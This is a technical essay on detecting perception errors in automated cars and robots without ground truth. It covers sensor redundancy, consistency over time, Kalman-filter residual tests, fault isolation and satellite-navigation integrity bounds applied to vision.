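# Checking machine perception without ground truth through redundancy, consistency over time and physical plausibility

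## Perception errors and the problem of checking them without ground truth

In robotics, perception turns raw sensor data into a description of the surroundings. To plan a path through traffic, an automated car's software can't use pixels and laser echoes directly. It needs a description of the scene, such as a cyclist 18 metres ahead moving at 5 metres per second. The perception system updates this description many times a second, and braking and steering depend on it. While driving, the car has no record of the true state of the traffic to compare the description with. Engineers therefore have to test it indirectly, by checking whether the sensors agree, whether successive outputs are consistent over time and whether the reported scene is physically possible.

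A self-driving car can combine a camera, a lidar and a radar. The camera captures colour and fine detail, enough to tell a red light from a green one, but it depends on available light. The lidar uses laser beams to build a cloud of points with accurate distances. The radar measures distance and speed, and keeps working in rain, snow and darkness. Commercial vehicles carry several of each sensor. Waymo (2024), the robotaxi company, lists 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars for its sixth-generation system. When Waymo (2026) announced driverless operation with that system, it described lidar and radar as the backup when a camera's view is limited.

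Perhaps ten times a second, software cleans up the incoming data and passes it to a neural network, a program trained on examples. The network outputs candidate objects, and a last stage removes duplicates, such as two overlapping boxes around the same pedestrian. The planner receives only the resulting list, in which each entry has a position, a speed and a class ("car", "pedestrian", "cyclist").

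Ground truth is the actual state of the world. Developers have it for a labelled dataset, because people have marked the objects, and for a simulator, because the simulator placed them. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) contrasts monitoring perception with monitoring ordinary software, where a checking program can usually read the state it needs to check. On the road, a monitor cannot simply read whether an object exists, because that is what the perception system is trying to determine.

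### Four ways for the list to be wrong

The list can contain an object that does not exist (a phantom object) or leave out one that does (a missed object). It can also put a real object in the wrong place or give it the wrong class, such as "car" for a pedestrian. Wrong speeds and sizes belong with misplaced objects because they are also errors in a measured quantity of a real object.

How large an error must be to matter depends on the situation. Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021) suggest two rough thresholds in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*. A position error of about 1 metre, half the width of a lane, can make a car appear to be in the wrong lane or a pedestrian on the wrong side of the kerb. A speed error of about 3 metres per second can make a standing pedestrian appear to be moving.

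The boundaries between the four errors are partly a matter of convention. Suppose a pedestrian stands 20 metres away and the list has one at 24 metres. A test that matches reports to real objects within 5 metres counts this as one pedestrian misplaced by 4 metres, while a test that matches within 2 metres counts it as a missed pedestrian plus a phantom. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (Hoss, 2023) lists other choices testers have to make, including how to treat hidden objects and which areas around the car are relevant. Two published miss rates may therefore measure different things if the testers chose differently.

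Researchers also disagree about how dangerous phantoms are. Buerkle and colleagues treat them as a comfort problem because they cause needless braking. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) analysed the hazards of a simulated emergency brake for pedestrians. They rated braking for a phantom as potentially fatal and noted that the driver would have no chance to counteract it. Treating phantoms as potentially fatal seems the safer default for any car that brakes hard on its own with traffic behind it.

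### Wrong without a malfunction

The car industry has a long-standing standard, ISO 26262, for hardware and software faults such as a broken camera cable. Many perception errors occur even when nothing has broken. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448, covers functional insufficiencies, where the specification has a gap or the system performs too poorly for the situation. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes.

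Neural networks are prone to giving wrong answers even when the computer executes them correctly, because nobody writes down the rule they follow. Developers supply examples, and training finds a function that fits them. The examples can't cover everything that can appear on a road, and no document states where the network stops being reliable. A pedestrian detector trained on summer scenes may miss people in winter coats, and a network may not recognize an overturned truck as a truck.

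Duplicate hardware does not expose a network's perception errors, because a second computer running the same network on the same image produces the same wrong output. The same problem can affect a whole fleet. *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (ABC13 Houston, 2026) describes a June 2026 recall of almost 4,000 vehicles whose software reportedly could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways. The recall came after several vehicles had driven into closed areas. According to the US road safety regulator, all of the recalled vehicles had the defect, so comparing one with another would not have exposed it.

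### What a safety argument assumes about perception

Before a car goes on the road, its makers assemble a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for a given use. Some steps in that argument concern perception. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers start from what the vehicle must do, work out what the perception component must contribute, and turn that into a measurable limit. For example, "Stop if a pedestrian is crossing" becomes a limit on how far off a pedestrian's reported position may be. This limit is an error assumption, because the rest of the argument relies on it.

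The first common form bounds the position error. If *p* is the true position and *p̂* the reported one, the assumption is |*p̂* − *p*| ≤ *ε* for some fixed *ε*. Borg and colleagues set *ε* at 50 centimetres for pedestrians within 80 metres. A planner can draw a circle of radius *ε* around each reported position, and the pedestrian will be inside it as long as the assumption holds.

Under the second form, the detector never misses the same object in more than *k* consecutive frames. A single missed frame is usually harmless because the tracker, the software that follows each object from frame to frame, keeps the object for a while without a new detection. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses a scenario with a stopped car ahead. The tracker drops the car after nine consecutive misses, and five more, fourteen in total, lead to a crash, so *k* must be 13 or less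 for the argument to hold. Borg and colleagues use a statistical version of this limit. In 99% of five-frame sequences, their detector may miss a pedestrian in at most one frame. At ten frames a second and their top speed of 70 kilometres per hour, the car travels nearly 10 metres in five frames.

A low average miss rate does not limit how many misses can occur in a row. The same safety case allows the detector to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. If misses were independent, the probability of five in a row would be 0.07⁵, or about 1.7 in a million. But misses often share a cause. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of errors in locating an oncoming car. Errors caused by rain or snow may be independent from frame to frame, but those caused by the car's own reflective surface will keep recurring. If the network cannot recognise an object,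 five misses in a row are about as likely as one.

Salay and colleagues also show where these assumptions enter the arithmetic of risk. For each dangerous kind of situation, such as a left turn across traffic, they write the probability of a crash caused by perception as a product:

P(crash) = P(situation) × P(error pattern | situation) × P(crash | situation and error pattern)

The first factor depends on where and how the car drives, perception determines the middle one, and the last depends on speeds, distances and brakes. Making an error assumption in effect means assuming that the middle factor is very small. If it isn't, good planning may not make up for it.

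*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) reports an experiment in a simulator, which ISO observes is the only place where a complete and objective scene is available. With perfect perception, the simulated car completed all 54 test scenarios safely. With a real perception module and the same controllers, 45 of the 54 ended unsafely, in a collision or outside the lane. The researchers then added a correction step with a mathematical safety guarantee, which made 33 of the 45 safe. In the other 12, the actual perception error fell outside the range they had estimated from data, so the guarantee, which assumed errors within that range, did not apply.

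### Monitors and their own errors

A monitor is a program that runs beside the perception system and raises an alarm when its tests indicate that the output is untrustworthy. It can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is an alarm when the output was good enough; a missed alarm is an unacceptable error that passes without one. (Much of the literature speaks of a monitor's "false positives" and "false negatives", which invites confusion with phantom and missed objects.)

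A more sensitive monitor normally misses fewer errors but raises more false alarms. At ten frames a second a car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so a monitor that wrongly rejects one good frame in a thousand interrupts the drive 36 times an hour. The usual responses to an alarm are emergency braking, which can be dangerous on a highway, and handing control to a human, which can be dangerous when there is no time to react. Cheng and colleagues also point out that the car keeps moving between the first missed frame and the alarm, and an alarm is of little use if it comes too late for the car to brake.

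*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), divides monitors into internal and external ones. An internal monitor is part of the network, which developers train to estimate its own uncertainty or withhold a prediction. An external monitor is a separate component, and the survey groups these by whether they observe the network's inputs, the activity of its hidden layers, its outputs, or data from other sensors. Checks of redundancy, consistency over time and physical plausibility mostly belong to the last two groups.

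Checks based on redundancy, consistency over time and physical plausibility differ from two better-known approaches, confidence scores and detectors of unfamiliar inputs. A confidence score is the network's estimate of how likely its output is to be correct, and it can be high even when the input is nothing the network was trained to recognize. When Cheng and colleagues showed 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained only on handwritten digits, it classified about 4,000 of them as some digit with a probability above 0.95. A missed object may have no score at all. *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitoring lidar detectors, notes that the detector may never have proposed a candidate for it. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs check whether an image resembles the training data, but Ferreira and colleagues stress that some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones still produce errors.

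### Violated and satisfied relations

Consistency checks use relations that hold for every true description of the world. For example, an object has one position at a time, whichever sensor measures it, and a car does not jump 30 metres sideways in a tenth of a second. Let *R* be the set of all outputs that satisfy such a relation. The truth is always in *R*, so any output outside *R* is wrong. An output inside *R* may still be wrong, because some errors also satisfy the relation.

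Suppose the camera channel puts a pedestrian at 20 metres and the lidar channel puts the same pedestrian at 26. We can tell without a label that at least one of them is wrong. If the safety argument assumes that both channels are accurate to within 50 centimetres, the 6-metre difference refutes that assumption, because two such channels could differ by at most 1 metre. The check does not show which channel is wrong. The comparison itself could also be wrong, if the two reports belong to different pedestrians. A failed check proves an error only to the extent that the relation it tests holds in every real scene, with enough tolerance for sensor noise.

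Now suppose that both channels report 20 metres. The pedestrian may be at 20 metres, or both channels may share an error. Checks of consistency over time can also miss an error that stays the same from one report to the next. One check that Buerkle and colleagues use predicts an object's next position from its reported position and speed, then compares the prediction with the next report. In its simplest form, an object at *x* with speed *v* should be at *x* + *v*Δ*t* after a time Δ*t*. If every reported position is off by the same distance *d*, the prediction is (*x* + *d*) + *v*Δ*t* and the next report is (*x* + *v*Δ*t*) + *d*. The two are equal, so the check passes whether *d* is 5 centimetres or 5 metres.

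Adding a relation that the offset violates makes some of these errors detectable. Buerkle and colleagues also compare each object with a grid of the places where the lidar has registered obstacles. If an object's reported position is shifted far enough away from the car, some lidar echoes match no reported object. Shifts towards the car are harder to catch this way, which the researchers accept because a car that underestimates a distance drives more cautiously. Each added relation reduces the set of errors that can pass undetected. Whether the remaining set is small enough to confirm an assumption such as the 50-centimetre limit depends on the assumption and on what else is known about the errors.

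A relation can also test for only one kind of error. The monitor in *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) defines a safety zone around the vehicle and requires a majority of independent perception paths to confirm each object reported inside it. This rejects a phantom that only one path reports, but it can't reveal a real pedestrian whom every path misses, because the monitor checks only reported objects. This is one reason misses are harder to catch than phantoms.

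## Fault detection from the gap between measurement and prediction

Long before cars used neural networks, aircraft engineers checked sensors without ground truth by predicting what a sensor should read and comparing the prediction with the actual reading. The difference is the residual. Noise keeps it from being exactly zero, so a monitor also needs a rule for how large a residual to tolerate. Chow's (1980) MIT doctoral thesis, *A Failure Detection System Design Methodology*, divides the work into a stage that generates residuals that stay near zero in normal operation and a stage that uses them to decide whether something has failed. Chow counts any unexpected change as a failure, even when no part has broken, so the definition also covers many perception errors.

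### Duplicate hardware and analytical redundancy

The simplest way to predict a sensor's reading is to install another sensor of the same kind. As with the camera and lidar, a disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, but with three, a monitor can identify the faulty one by voting. Alan Willsky of MIT gives the rule in a lecture printed in *Fault Tolerance Design and Redundancy Management Techniques* (1980), a volume from AGARD, NATO's aerospace research group. For readings *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃, the second sensor has failed if *y*₁ − *y*₂ and *y*₂ − *y*₃ are both large and have opposite signs. If only *y*₁ − *y*₂ is large, the first sensor has failed.

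Voting needs at least three sensors for each quantity, and Willsky notes that it misses effects that alter all of them in the same way, such as a temperature change. Ibargüengoytia, Sucar and Vadera (2013), in *A Probabilistic Model for Sensor Validation*, also point out that fitting more sensors might weaken the wall of a pressure vessel.

Analytical redundancy replaces a duplicate sensor with a calculation. Four accelerometers pointing in different directions measure acceleration in three dimensions, so three of them are enough to calculate what the fourth should read. Other relations connect readings over time. A monitor can check a speed sensor against an accelerometer because speed *v* and acceleration *a* should satisfy *v*(*k*+1) = *v*(*k*) + *Ta*(*k*), where *T* is the time between readings.

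A parity relation is a combination of readings that should come to zero whatever the true state is. Suppose the readings form a vector *y* = *Cx* + *f*. Here *x* is the unknown true state, the known matrix *C* gives what each sensor should read in that state, and *f* contains the errors. Now choose a row of weights *w* for which *wC* = 0. Then

*wy* = *wCx* + *wf* = *wf*

The unknown state has dropped out and only the errors remain, which is why the test needs no ground truth.

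The same algebra works for systems that change over time. The vector *y* then holds readings from successive moments, and the monitor subtracts the effect of known commands, such as engine force. Because no model is exact, *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems* (Chow and Willsky, 1984) treats the choice of weights as a minimax problem, seeking the relation that model errors and noise disturb least in the worst case. For an aircraft, the relation between speed and acceleration is a law of motion, so a residual based on it is dependable. The aerodynamic relation between speed and force comes from measurements and can be quite inaccurate, so a residual based on it may be large even when every sensor works.

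### Residuals from parity relations and observers

Chow shows that one relation can produce residuals with very different behaviour. The speed relation gives a direct parity residual, *v*(*k*) − *v*(*k*−1) − *Ta*(*k*−1). Alternatively, the monitor can take a single speed reading at the start, keep adding the measured acceleration, and compare the running total with later speed readings. It can also use an observer, a model that runs beside the real system and corrects itself by a fraction *h* of each residual *r*:

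*v̂*(*k*+1) = *v̂*(*k*) + *Ta*(*k*) + *hr*(*k*), where *r*(*k*) = *v*(*k*) − *v̂*(*k*)

The table gives the size of each residual when a sensor develops a constant error during operation, with readings taken ten times a second and *h* = 0.2.

| Residual | Speed sensor starts reading 2 m/s too high | Accelerometer starts reading 0.5 m/s² too high | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct parity relation | 2 m/s for one step, then zero | constant 0.05 m/s | does not accumulate |
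| Running total from the first reading | constant 2 m/s | grows by 0.5 m/s every second | accumulates |
| Observer | 2 m/s at first, about 0.2 m/s after ten steps | settles at 0.25 m/s | stays bounded |

A monitor that uses the direct relation has only one chance to detect the speed error. The running total keeps the error visible, but it also accumulates accelerometer noise until someone resets it. If the speed sensor already reads 2 m/s too high at the first reading, none of the three residuals reveals the error, because the predictions start from the same wrong value.

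### The Kalman filter and the chi-square threshold

A Kalman filter is an observer that sets the size of its correction from the uncertainty of its prediction and of the measurement. Its residual is the innovation, *ν* = *z* − *Hx̂*, where *z* is the measurement, *x̂* the predicted state and *H* a matrix that converts a state into the expected measurement. The filter also calculates how much the innovation should vary, as a covariance matrix *S* = *HPH*ᵀ + *R*, in which *P* describes the uncertainty of the prediction and *R* that of the measurement. A monitor combines them into one number, the normalised innovation squared:

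*q* = *ν*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*ν*

For a single measured quantity, *q* is the gap divided by its expected standard deviation, then squared. A gap of 3 metres gives a *q* of 36 if the expected standard deviation is 0.5 metres, and 1 if it is 3 metres.

When the model is correct and the noise is Gaussian, *q* follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each measured quantity. The designer chooses an acceptable false-alarm probability and reads the matching threshold from the distribution.

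Exceeding the threshold once calls for different treatment from exceeding it repeatedly. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends rejecting single gross outliers and tracking a moving average of *q* for each sensor to detect slow degradation. In experiments in *Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques* (2025), a test on single samples caught a short spike but performed poorly on intermittent dropouts, while a moving average caught a persistent anomaly. The racing car in *Toward the Cognitive-Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (Shan, Lou and colleagues, 2026), which reached 256 km/h, gives less weight to position measurements with unusually large residuals.

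The detector in *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) labels a robot "suspect" after a set number of consecutive triggers and "faulty" after a longer run, and it makes no new declarations while its own uncertainty is high. Requiring two triggers in a row would delay the alarm, but for a monitor that wrongly rejects one good frame in a thousand, it would reduce false alarms from 36 an hour to about one in 28 hours, provided the noise in one sample is independent of the noise in the next.

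### Three sensors and one car

Suppose three sensors measure the distance to a car as 40.1, 39.8 and 43.0 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The best estimate from equally accurate sensors is the mean, 40.97 metres. The residuals are −0.87, −1.17 and 2.03 metres, and their squares add up to 6.25. Dividing by the variance, 0.5² = 0.25, gives a statistic of about 25. It has two degrees of freedom, because the monitor estimates one distance from three readings. Healthy sensors would produce a value this large about four times in a million. The statistic is above the 0.1% threshold of about 13.8, so the monitor raises an alarm.

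To find the faulty sensor, the monitor can leave out one sensor at a time and repeat the test on the other two. The threshold for one degree of freedom is 10.8. The statistic is 20.5 without the first sensor, 16.8 without the second and 0.2 without the third. The third sensor is therefore probably the faulty one, provided that only one has failed. The test would give the same results if the car were really at 43 metres and the other two sensors shared an error of about 3 metres.

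Adding 3 metres to all three readings raises the mean by 3 metres and leaves the residuals unchanged, so the statistic is still 25. This is more serious when the sensors agree. Readings of 40.1, 39.8 and 40.0 metres give a statistic of 0.19, and so do readings of 43.1, 42.8 and 43.0. If the car is at 40 metres, every reading in the second set is wrong by about 3 metres, but the set passes the test by the same margin as the first.

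Parity relations cannot detect a shared offset in this example because *C* is a column of three ones. The offset therefore has the same form as a real change in distance, and any weights that cancel the distance also cancel the offset. A different formula would not help. Nyberg and Nielsen show in *Parity Functions as Universal Residual Generators and Tool for Fault Detectability Analysis* that an extended version of Chow and Willsky's scheme can generate every possible residual generator for a linear system. An error that cancels in all of them can be found only by adding a new source of information, such as a sensor that does not share the offset.

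The test can also miss an error in a single sensor. If one of the three reads *b* metres too far and noise is ignored, the statistic is (2/3)*b*²/0.25, which reaches the threshold only when *b* is about 2.3 metres. An error of 1 metre, twice the limit of 50 centimetres that Borg and colleagues set for pedestrians, adds only 2.7 to the statistic. A pass therefore doesn't confirm that the error is within 50 centimetres, even when the sensors are independent, although methods from satellite navigation can bound the undetected error.

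### Giving each fault its own pattern

Engineers can design each residual to be unaffected by a particular component. Chow's example has two sensors and an actuator, the part that carries out commands. It uses three parity relations, each omitting a different one of these components. When a component fails, the two relations that include it stop holding, while the third still holds. Timing can disrupt this pattern. Here, a fault in the second sensor affects one relation a step before the other, so a monitor that decides immediately would wrongly identify the actuator as the faulty component.

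The relative sizes of the residuals also help identify the faulty sensor. In the distance example, an error in the third sensor alone would produce residuals in the proportion −1 : −1 : 2, and the observed −0.87, −1.17 and 2.03 are close to that. But equal errors in the first two sensors would produce the same proportion, so attributing the fault to the third sensor is justified only if one fault is more likely than two matching ones.

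Ibargüengoytia and colleagues apply the idea to a gas turbine with sensors for power, temperature, pressure and fuel. Their program predicts each reading from the readings most closely related to it. A broken temperature sensor also spoils the predictions for power and fuel, so every sensor except pressure appears faulty. Each sensor's failure produces its own pattern of apparent faults, and the program looks up the observed pattern in a table. Some combinations remain ambiguous. For example, a temperature fault alone gives the same pattern as simultaneous faults in temperature and fuel. Larger perception systems need diagnostic graphs to keep track of such patterns.

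Another option, which Willsky's lecture develops in detail, is to run a bank of Kalman filters, each built on a different hypothesis about faults. One hypothesis might be that a sensor has failed and always reads zero, and another that everything works. At every step, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the hypotheses whose filters predict the measurements well. Engineers have to keep every probability above zero, because Bayes' rule could never raise a probability of zero, even if that fault occurred later.

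### What breaks for learned perception

All of these methods need a way to calculate the expected measurement from the state. For a laser rangefinder this is easy, since a car 40 metres away should give a reading of 40 metres. To predict a camera image, the monitor would also need the colour of the car, the position of the sun, the reflections on the road and much other information that the vehicle doesn't have.

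Engineers therefore often treat the network's output as the measurement. In *Continuous Ground-Truth Construction and a Recovery Policy for Air--Water Robotic Tracking* (2026), a Kalman filter predicts the position and size of a box around the target. It accepts the visual tracker's box only if four values stay within limits: the tracker's confidence, the normalised innovation, the movement of the centre and the change in size. If any check fails, the filter keeps its own prediction. These checks catch sudden jumps. But the prediction is based on boxes the filter accepted earlier, so a tracker that has settled on the wrong object can keep passing if that object moves smoothly and the confidence stays high.

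The errors are also rarely Gaussian. In *When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot*, Lanegger, Oleynikova and colleagues (2026) studied programs that estimate a drone's motion by combining motion sensors with a camera, lidar or radar. They write that engineers tune the covariances until the robot performs acceptably, so the covariances no longer describe the real uncertainty and a chi-square threshold loses its meaning. An estimator can also have small residuals when its position is wrong, because it can reduce the residuals by changing its estimate of the motion sensors' bias.

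Willsky was less concerned about non-Gaussian noise and reported that it caused essentially no loss of performance in his applications. The two views may be compatible, because Willsky was comparing filters with one another, which depends less on the exact shape of the noise than a 0.1% threshold does. *A Robust Fault Detection Filter for Linear Time-Varying System with Non-Gaussian Noise* (2025) drops the Gaussian assumption, but its filter still needs a linear model of how the state produces the measurement, which a camera network lacks.

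Lanegger and colleagues look for jitter instead of large residuals. A drone's real speed changes fairly smoothly, but a failing estimator tends to produce a jumpy speed estimate, so they measure how much rapid variation that estimate contained over the last second. In 23 minutes of outdoor flight data, the method found 51% to 60% of the labelled failures, depending on the estimator, and 61% to 84% of its alarms were correct. There was no reliable ground truth outdoors, so the researchers labelled an estimator as faulty when it disagreed with two others that agreed, and labelled by hand only where several had clearly drifted. A subtle error shared by two estimators could therefore be labelled as healthy. On another flight with ground truth, the method classified one estimator's condition correctly 85% of the time. The method has difficulty detecting slow drift, which contains little jitter.

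A detector outputs a set of objects, so the monitor must also match each detection to a track before it can calculate a residual. Shan and colleagues' racing car does this partly by distance. Suppose a tracker predicts a car at 40 metres, accepts matches within 3 metres, and receives a detection at 46 metres. The tracker treats the detection as a possible new car and the old car as temporarily unseen, so the 6-metre residual never reaches the chi-square test. The residuals that do reach the test are small partly because the matching step has already removed the large ones. A missed object that never had a track produces no residual.

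Some researchers train a network to recognise implausible observations, so they don't need a hand-written model. *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* does this for simulated vehicles joining a highway.

In one run from this 2025 paper, a vehicle's observations of another car begin to drift from the truth at step 4, so the other car seems to keep accelerating when a normal driver would not. The network flags the fault at step 7. It was wrong in 449 of 69,456 judgements. But it compares observations with normal driving in the simulator, so a real driver who accelerates unexpectedly could trigger the same alarm.

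### Predicting the test results under each fault

Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, predict the results of a few simple tests on the perception system instead of whole images. They make separate predictions for each fault that might be present. The approach resembles Willsky's bank of filters, but it can also change the robot's movements to make the faults easier to distinguish. It needs no duplicate sensor.

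Their example is a simulated spacecraft navigating around an asteroid with one camera. Six reliability tests summarise the camera's output, using measures such as the number of visual features found, the number that stay still between images, image sharpness and apparent motion between frames. The researchers consider three faults, and assume that only one occurs at a time: a scene that moves too fast, a damaged sensor, and a view with too little visible detail.

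For each fault, the program asks what the tests would show if that fault were present and the spacecraft applied a given control input. This is the counterfactual part. Let *r* be the test results, *x* the spacecraft's state, *u* the control input and *δⱼ* fault *j*. The predicted distribution is

p(*r* | *u*, *δⱼ*) = ∫ p(*r* | *x*, *δⱼ*) p(*x* | past states, *u*) d*x*

The first term inside the integral gives the likely test results for a given fault and a given spacecraft position and orientation. The researchers estimate it from 30 randomised fault scenarios. The second term predicts the spacecraft's position and orientation. When the real results arrive, Bayes' rule shifts probability towards the faults that made those results most likely.

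In the passive version, the spacecraft follows its normal path and declares a fault when some fault explains the results sufficiently better than healthy operation does. The active version also chooses the control input. It scores each candidate input by how far the predicted results under a fault differ from those under healthy operation and under the other faults. It measures this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate. The score gives more weight to faults that currently seem more likely and includes a penalty for straying too far from the planned path. A tree search looks for the input with the best score. In practice, the spacecraft turns slightly to get a more informative view.

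Han and colleagues compared the active and passive versions with fixed thresholds and with random control inputs. All four methods identified severe faults within 0.4 seconds, but only the active version identified the correct fault when the faults were mild. The passive version missed the motion fault, and the performance of the fixed thresholds varied with the scene. Random movements did worse than chosen ones, so the benefit came from selecting informative movements rather than from movement alone.

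The experiment is a favourable case because the simulation uses known landmarks on the asteroid, so the program can calculate how many should be visible from any position. Developers would have no such complete model of a street, and they would have to measure the test results for each fault across many kinds of scene. A car in traffic also has less room to turn for a better view. Once the program has declared a fault, it divides all the probability among the three listed faults, so it would mistake an unlisted fault for whichever of the three fits best. Its predictions also depend on the spacecraft's estimated position and orientation, which come from the same camera system that it is testing, so an error in this estimate can distort the predictions.

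## Error bounds from satellite navigation applied to vision

An aircraft descending through cloud may depend on a satellite receiver for its position. The receiver can raise an alarm when its measurements disagree, but a moderate error can pass this test, as in the example of the three distance sensors. Aviation authorities therefore also require a bound on the error that could remain. As Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011) explains, nobody knows the true error during a flight, so the crew has to stop relying on the system when the calculated bound exceeds a limit.

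In satellite navigation, the alert limit is the largest error that an operation can tolerate. The protection level is a calculated error bound, which engineers design so that the probability of a larger error without an alarm stays within a permitted integrity risk. The system is available while the protection level is below the alert limit, and availability is the share of time that it is available. Continuity is the probability that a system available at the start of an operation stays available until the end. The requirements cover continuity as well as integrity risk because false alarms interrupt aircraft approaches.

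*Advanced RAIM*, a chapter from Stanford University, gives the figures for LPV-200, a satellite-guided approach that lets an aircraft descend to about 200 feet before the pilot must see the runway.

| Requirement | Meaning | Value for LPV-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Alert limit | Largest tolerable position error | 35 m vertically, 40 m horizontally |
| Time to alert | Longest permitted delay before the alarm | 6 seconds |
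| Integrity risk | Probability that the error exceeds the alert limit without a timely alarm | 2 in 10 million per approach |
| Continuity risk | Probability of losing the service during the approach | 8 in a million per 15 seconds |

Good accuracy alone doesn't meet these requirements. LPV-200 also requires 95% of vertical errors to be below 4 metres, but that doesn't limit the size of the other 5%. The integrity requirement concerns errors that are allowed in no more than one approach in five million.

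### The part of a fault that leaves no residual

The standard way to calculate the bound on board is receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). It has supported horizontal guidance for hundreds of thousands of aircraft since the mid-1990s, according to *Testing Continuity and Integrity for Advanced RAIM and Similar Systems* (Blanch, Walter and Liu, 2026). A satellite receiver measures its distance to each satellite from the travel time of a radio signal. It must solve for four unknowns, its three position coordinates and its clock error, so every satellite beyond the fourth adds redundancy.

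*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) sets out the derivation and applies it to cameras. It starts from

*z* = *Hx* + *v* + *f*

Here *z* lists *n* measurements, each divided by its standard deviation, and *x* contains the *m* unknowns. The matrix *H* converts the unknowns into expected measurements, *v* is ordinary noise, and *f* contains the faults, which are zero when everything works. The least-squares estimate is *x̂* = *H*†*z*, where *H*† = (*H*ᵀ*H*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ. The residual is therefore:

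*r* = *z* − *Hx̂* = (*I* − *HH*†)(*v* + *f*)

The unknown true state has cancelled, as it does in a parity relation. But part of the fault has cancelled too. Any fault splits into two pieces:

*f* = *HH*†*f* + (*I* − *HH*†)*f*

The first piece equals *Hd*, where *d* = *H*†*f*. Healthy instruments would show the same changes if the true state had moved by *d*, so the estimate moves by *d* and the residual does not change. This piece is the part of the fault that lies in the column space of *H*, the set of all vectors of the form *Hd*, and only the second piece affects the residual.

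For the three distance sensors, the absorbed part is the average of their errors. If only the third reads 3 metres too far, the estimate absorbs 1 metre, and the remaining −1, −1 and 2 metres appear in the residual. If all three share the same error, the estimate absorbs all of it.

Without further assumptions, the protection level is therefore infinite. A fault in the column space leaves the same residual whether it is a metre or a kilometre. RAIM gets a finite bound by restricting faults to a list of hypotheses, such as "satellite 3 is faulty and the others are healthy". Each hypothesis allows an error of any size in the listed measurements and none in the rest, and each has an assumed probability.

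### From the worst undetected fault to a protection level

For each hypothesis, the receiver looks for the fault that does the most damage for the least visible residual. It measures this with a slope:

*g* = |error in the estimate| / |residual| = |(*H*†*f*)ⱼ| / ‖(*I* − *HH*†)*f*‖

The index *j* denotes one unknown, such as height. When the slope is steep, a fault can move the height estimate a long way while barely affecting the residual. The slope is infinite for a fault entirely in the column space.

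The receiver next calculates the largest fault that the test could plausibly miss. RAIM applies the chi-square test to the squared length of the residual, with *n* − *m* degrees of freedom. A fault raises this statistic by an amount that depends on *λ*, the length of the fault's visible part. The receiver finds *λ̄*, the value of *λ* at which the probability of missing the fault equals the maximum that the risk budget allows. This maximum is higher for rarer faults.

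The protection level adds the effect of the worst undetected fault to a margin for noise:

PLⱼ = *g*max *λ̄* + *kσ*ⱼ

where *g*max is the steepest slope among all the hypotheses, *σ*ⱼ is the standard deviation of the estimate in ordinary operation, and *k* sets how far into the tail of the noise the margin has to reach.

This makes it possible to calculate what a passed test establishes for the three distance sensors, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. Suppose that each develops a fault with a probability of 1 in 10,000, independently of the others, and that the permitted integrity risk is one in a million. Let the test miss one single-sensor fault in a thousand, which uses up 0.3 of that one in a million. With the 0.1% false-alarm threshold, *λ̄* is then about 6.7. It corresponds to an error of 4.1 metres in one sensor, which moves the mean by 1.37 metres. Allowing the same share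 of risk for noise adds 1.48 metres, so the protection level is about 2.85 metres. (Two sensors failing together would add only 0.03 in a million, if their faults really are independent.)

Readings of 40.1, 39.8 and 40.0 metres pass the test comfortably, but the error bound they support is 2.85 metres, which exceeds the 50-centimetre limit that Borg and colleagues assumed for pedestrians. The protection level is proportional to the noise, so meeting that limit would require sensors with a standard deviation of about 9 centimetres. If the hypotheses include a fault shared equally by all three sensors, there is no finite bound.

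### Solution separation and whole constellations

Solution separation, another form of RAIM, compares position estimates instead of residuals. *Solution separation versus residual-based RAIM* (Joerger, Chan and Pervan, 2014) derives both forms from the same definitions of risk. For each hypothesis, the receiver calculates a position without the suspect measurements and checks how far it is from the position based on all the measurements. With the readings of 40.1, 39.8 and 43.0 metres, the full estimate is 40.97 metres and the estimate without the third sensor is 39.95 metres, a separation of 1.02 metres.

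If the third sensor is the faulty one, its fault cannot affect the 39.95. The error of the full estimate is then at most the separation plus the ordinary error of the reduced estimate. When every separation is below its threshold *T*ₖ, the protection level is the value of PL that solves

2*Q*(PL/*σ*₀) + Σ *p*ₖ *Q*((PL − *T*ₖ)/*σ*ₖ) = permitted risk

*Q*(*u*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *u*, *p*ₖ is the probability of hypothesis *k*, and *σ*₀ and *σ*ₖ are the standard deviations of the full and reduced estimates. The bound depends on the fault probabilities, which cannot be measured during the flight.

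Ordinary RAIM covers one faulty satellite at a time. Advanced RAIM, whose standards Blanch and colleagues describe as still in development, combines up to four constellations, including GPS and Galileo, so it has to consider several faults at once. The difficult case is a wide fault, which affects many satellites of one constellation. In the worst case, the wrong measurements all agree on a wrong position, so a check within that constellation passes. *Advanced RAIM* mentions two such events in the Russian GLONASS system and identifies a plausible cause in the Earth-orientation data that all satellites of a constellation share.

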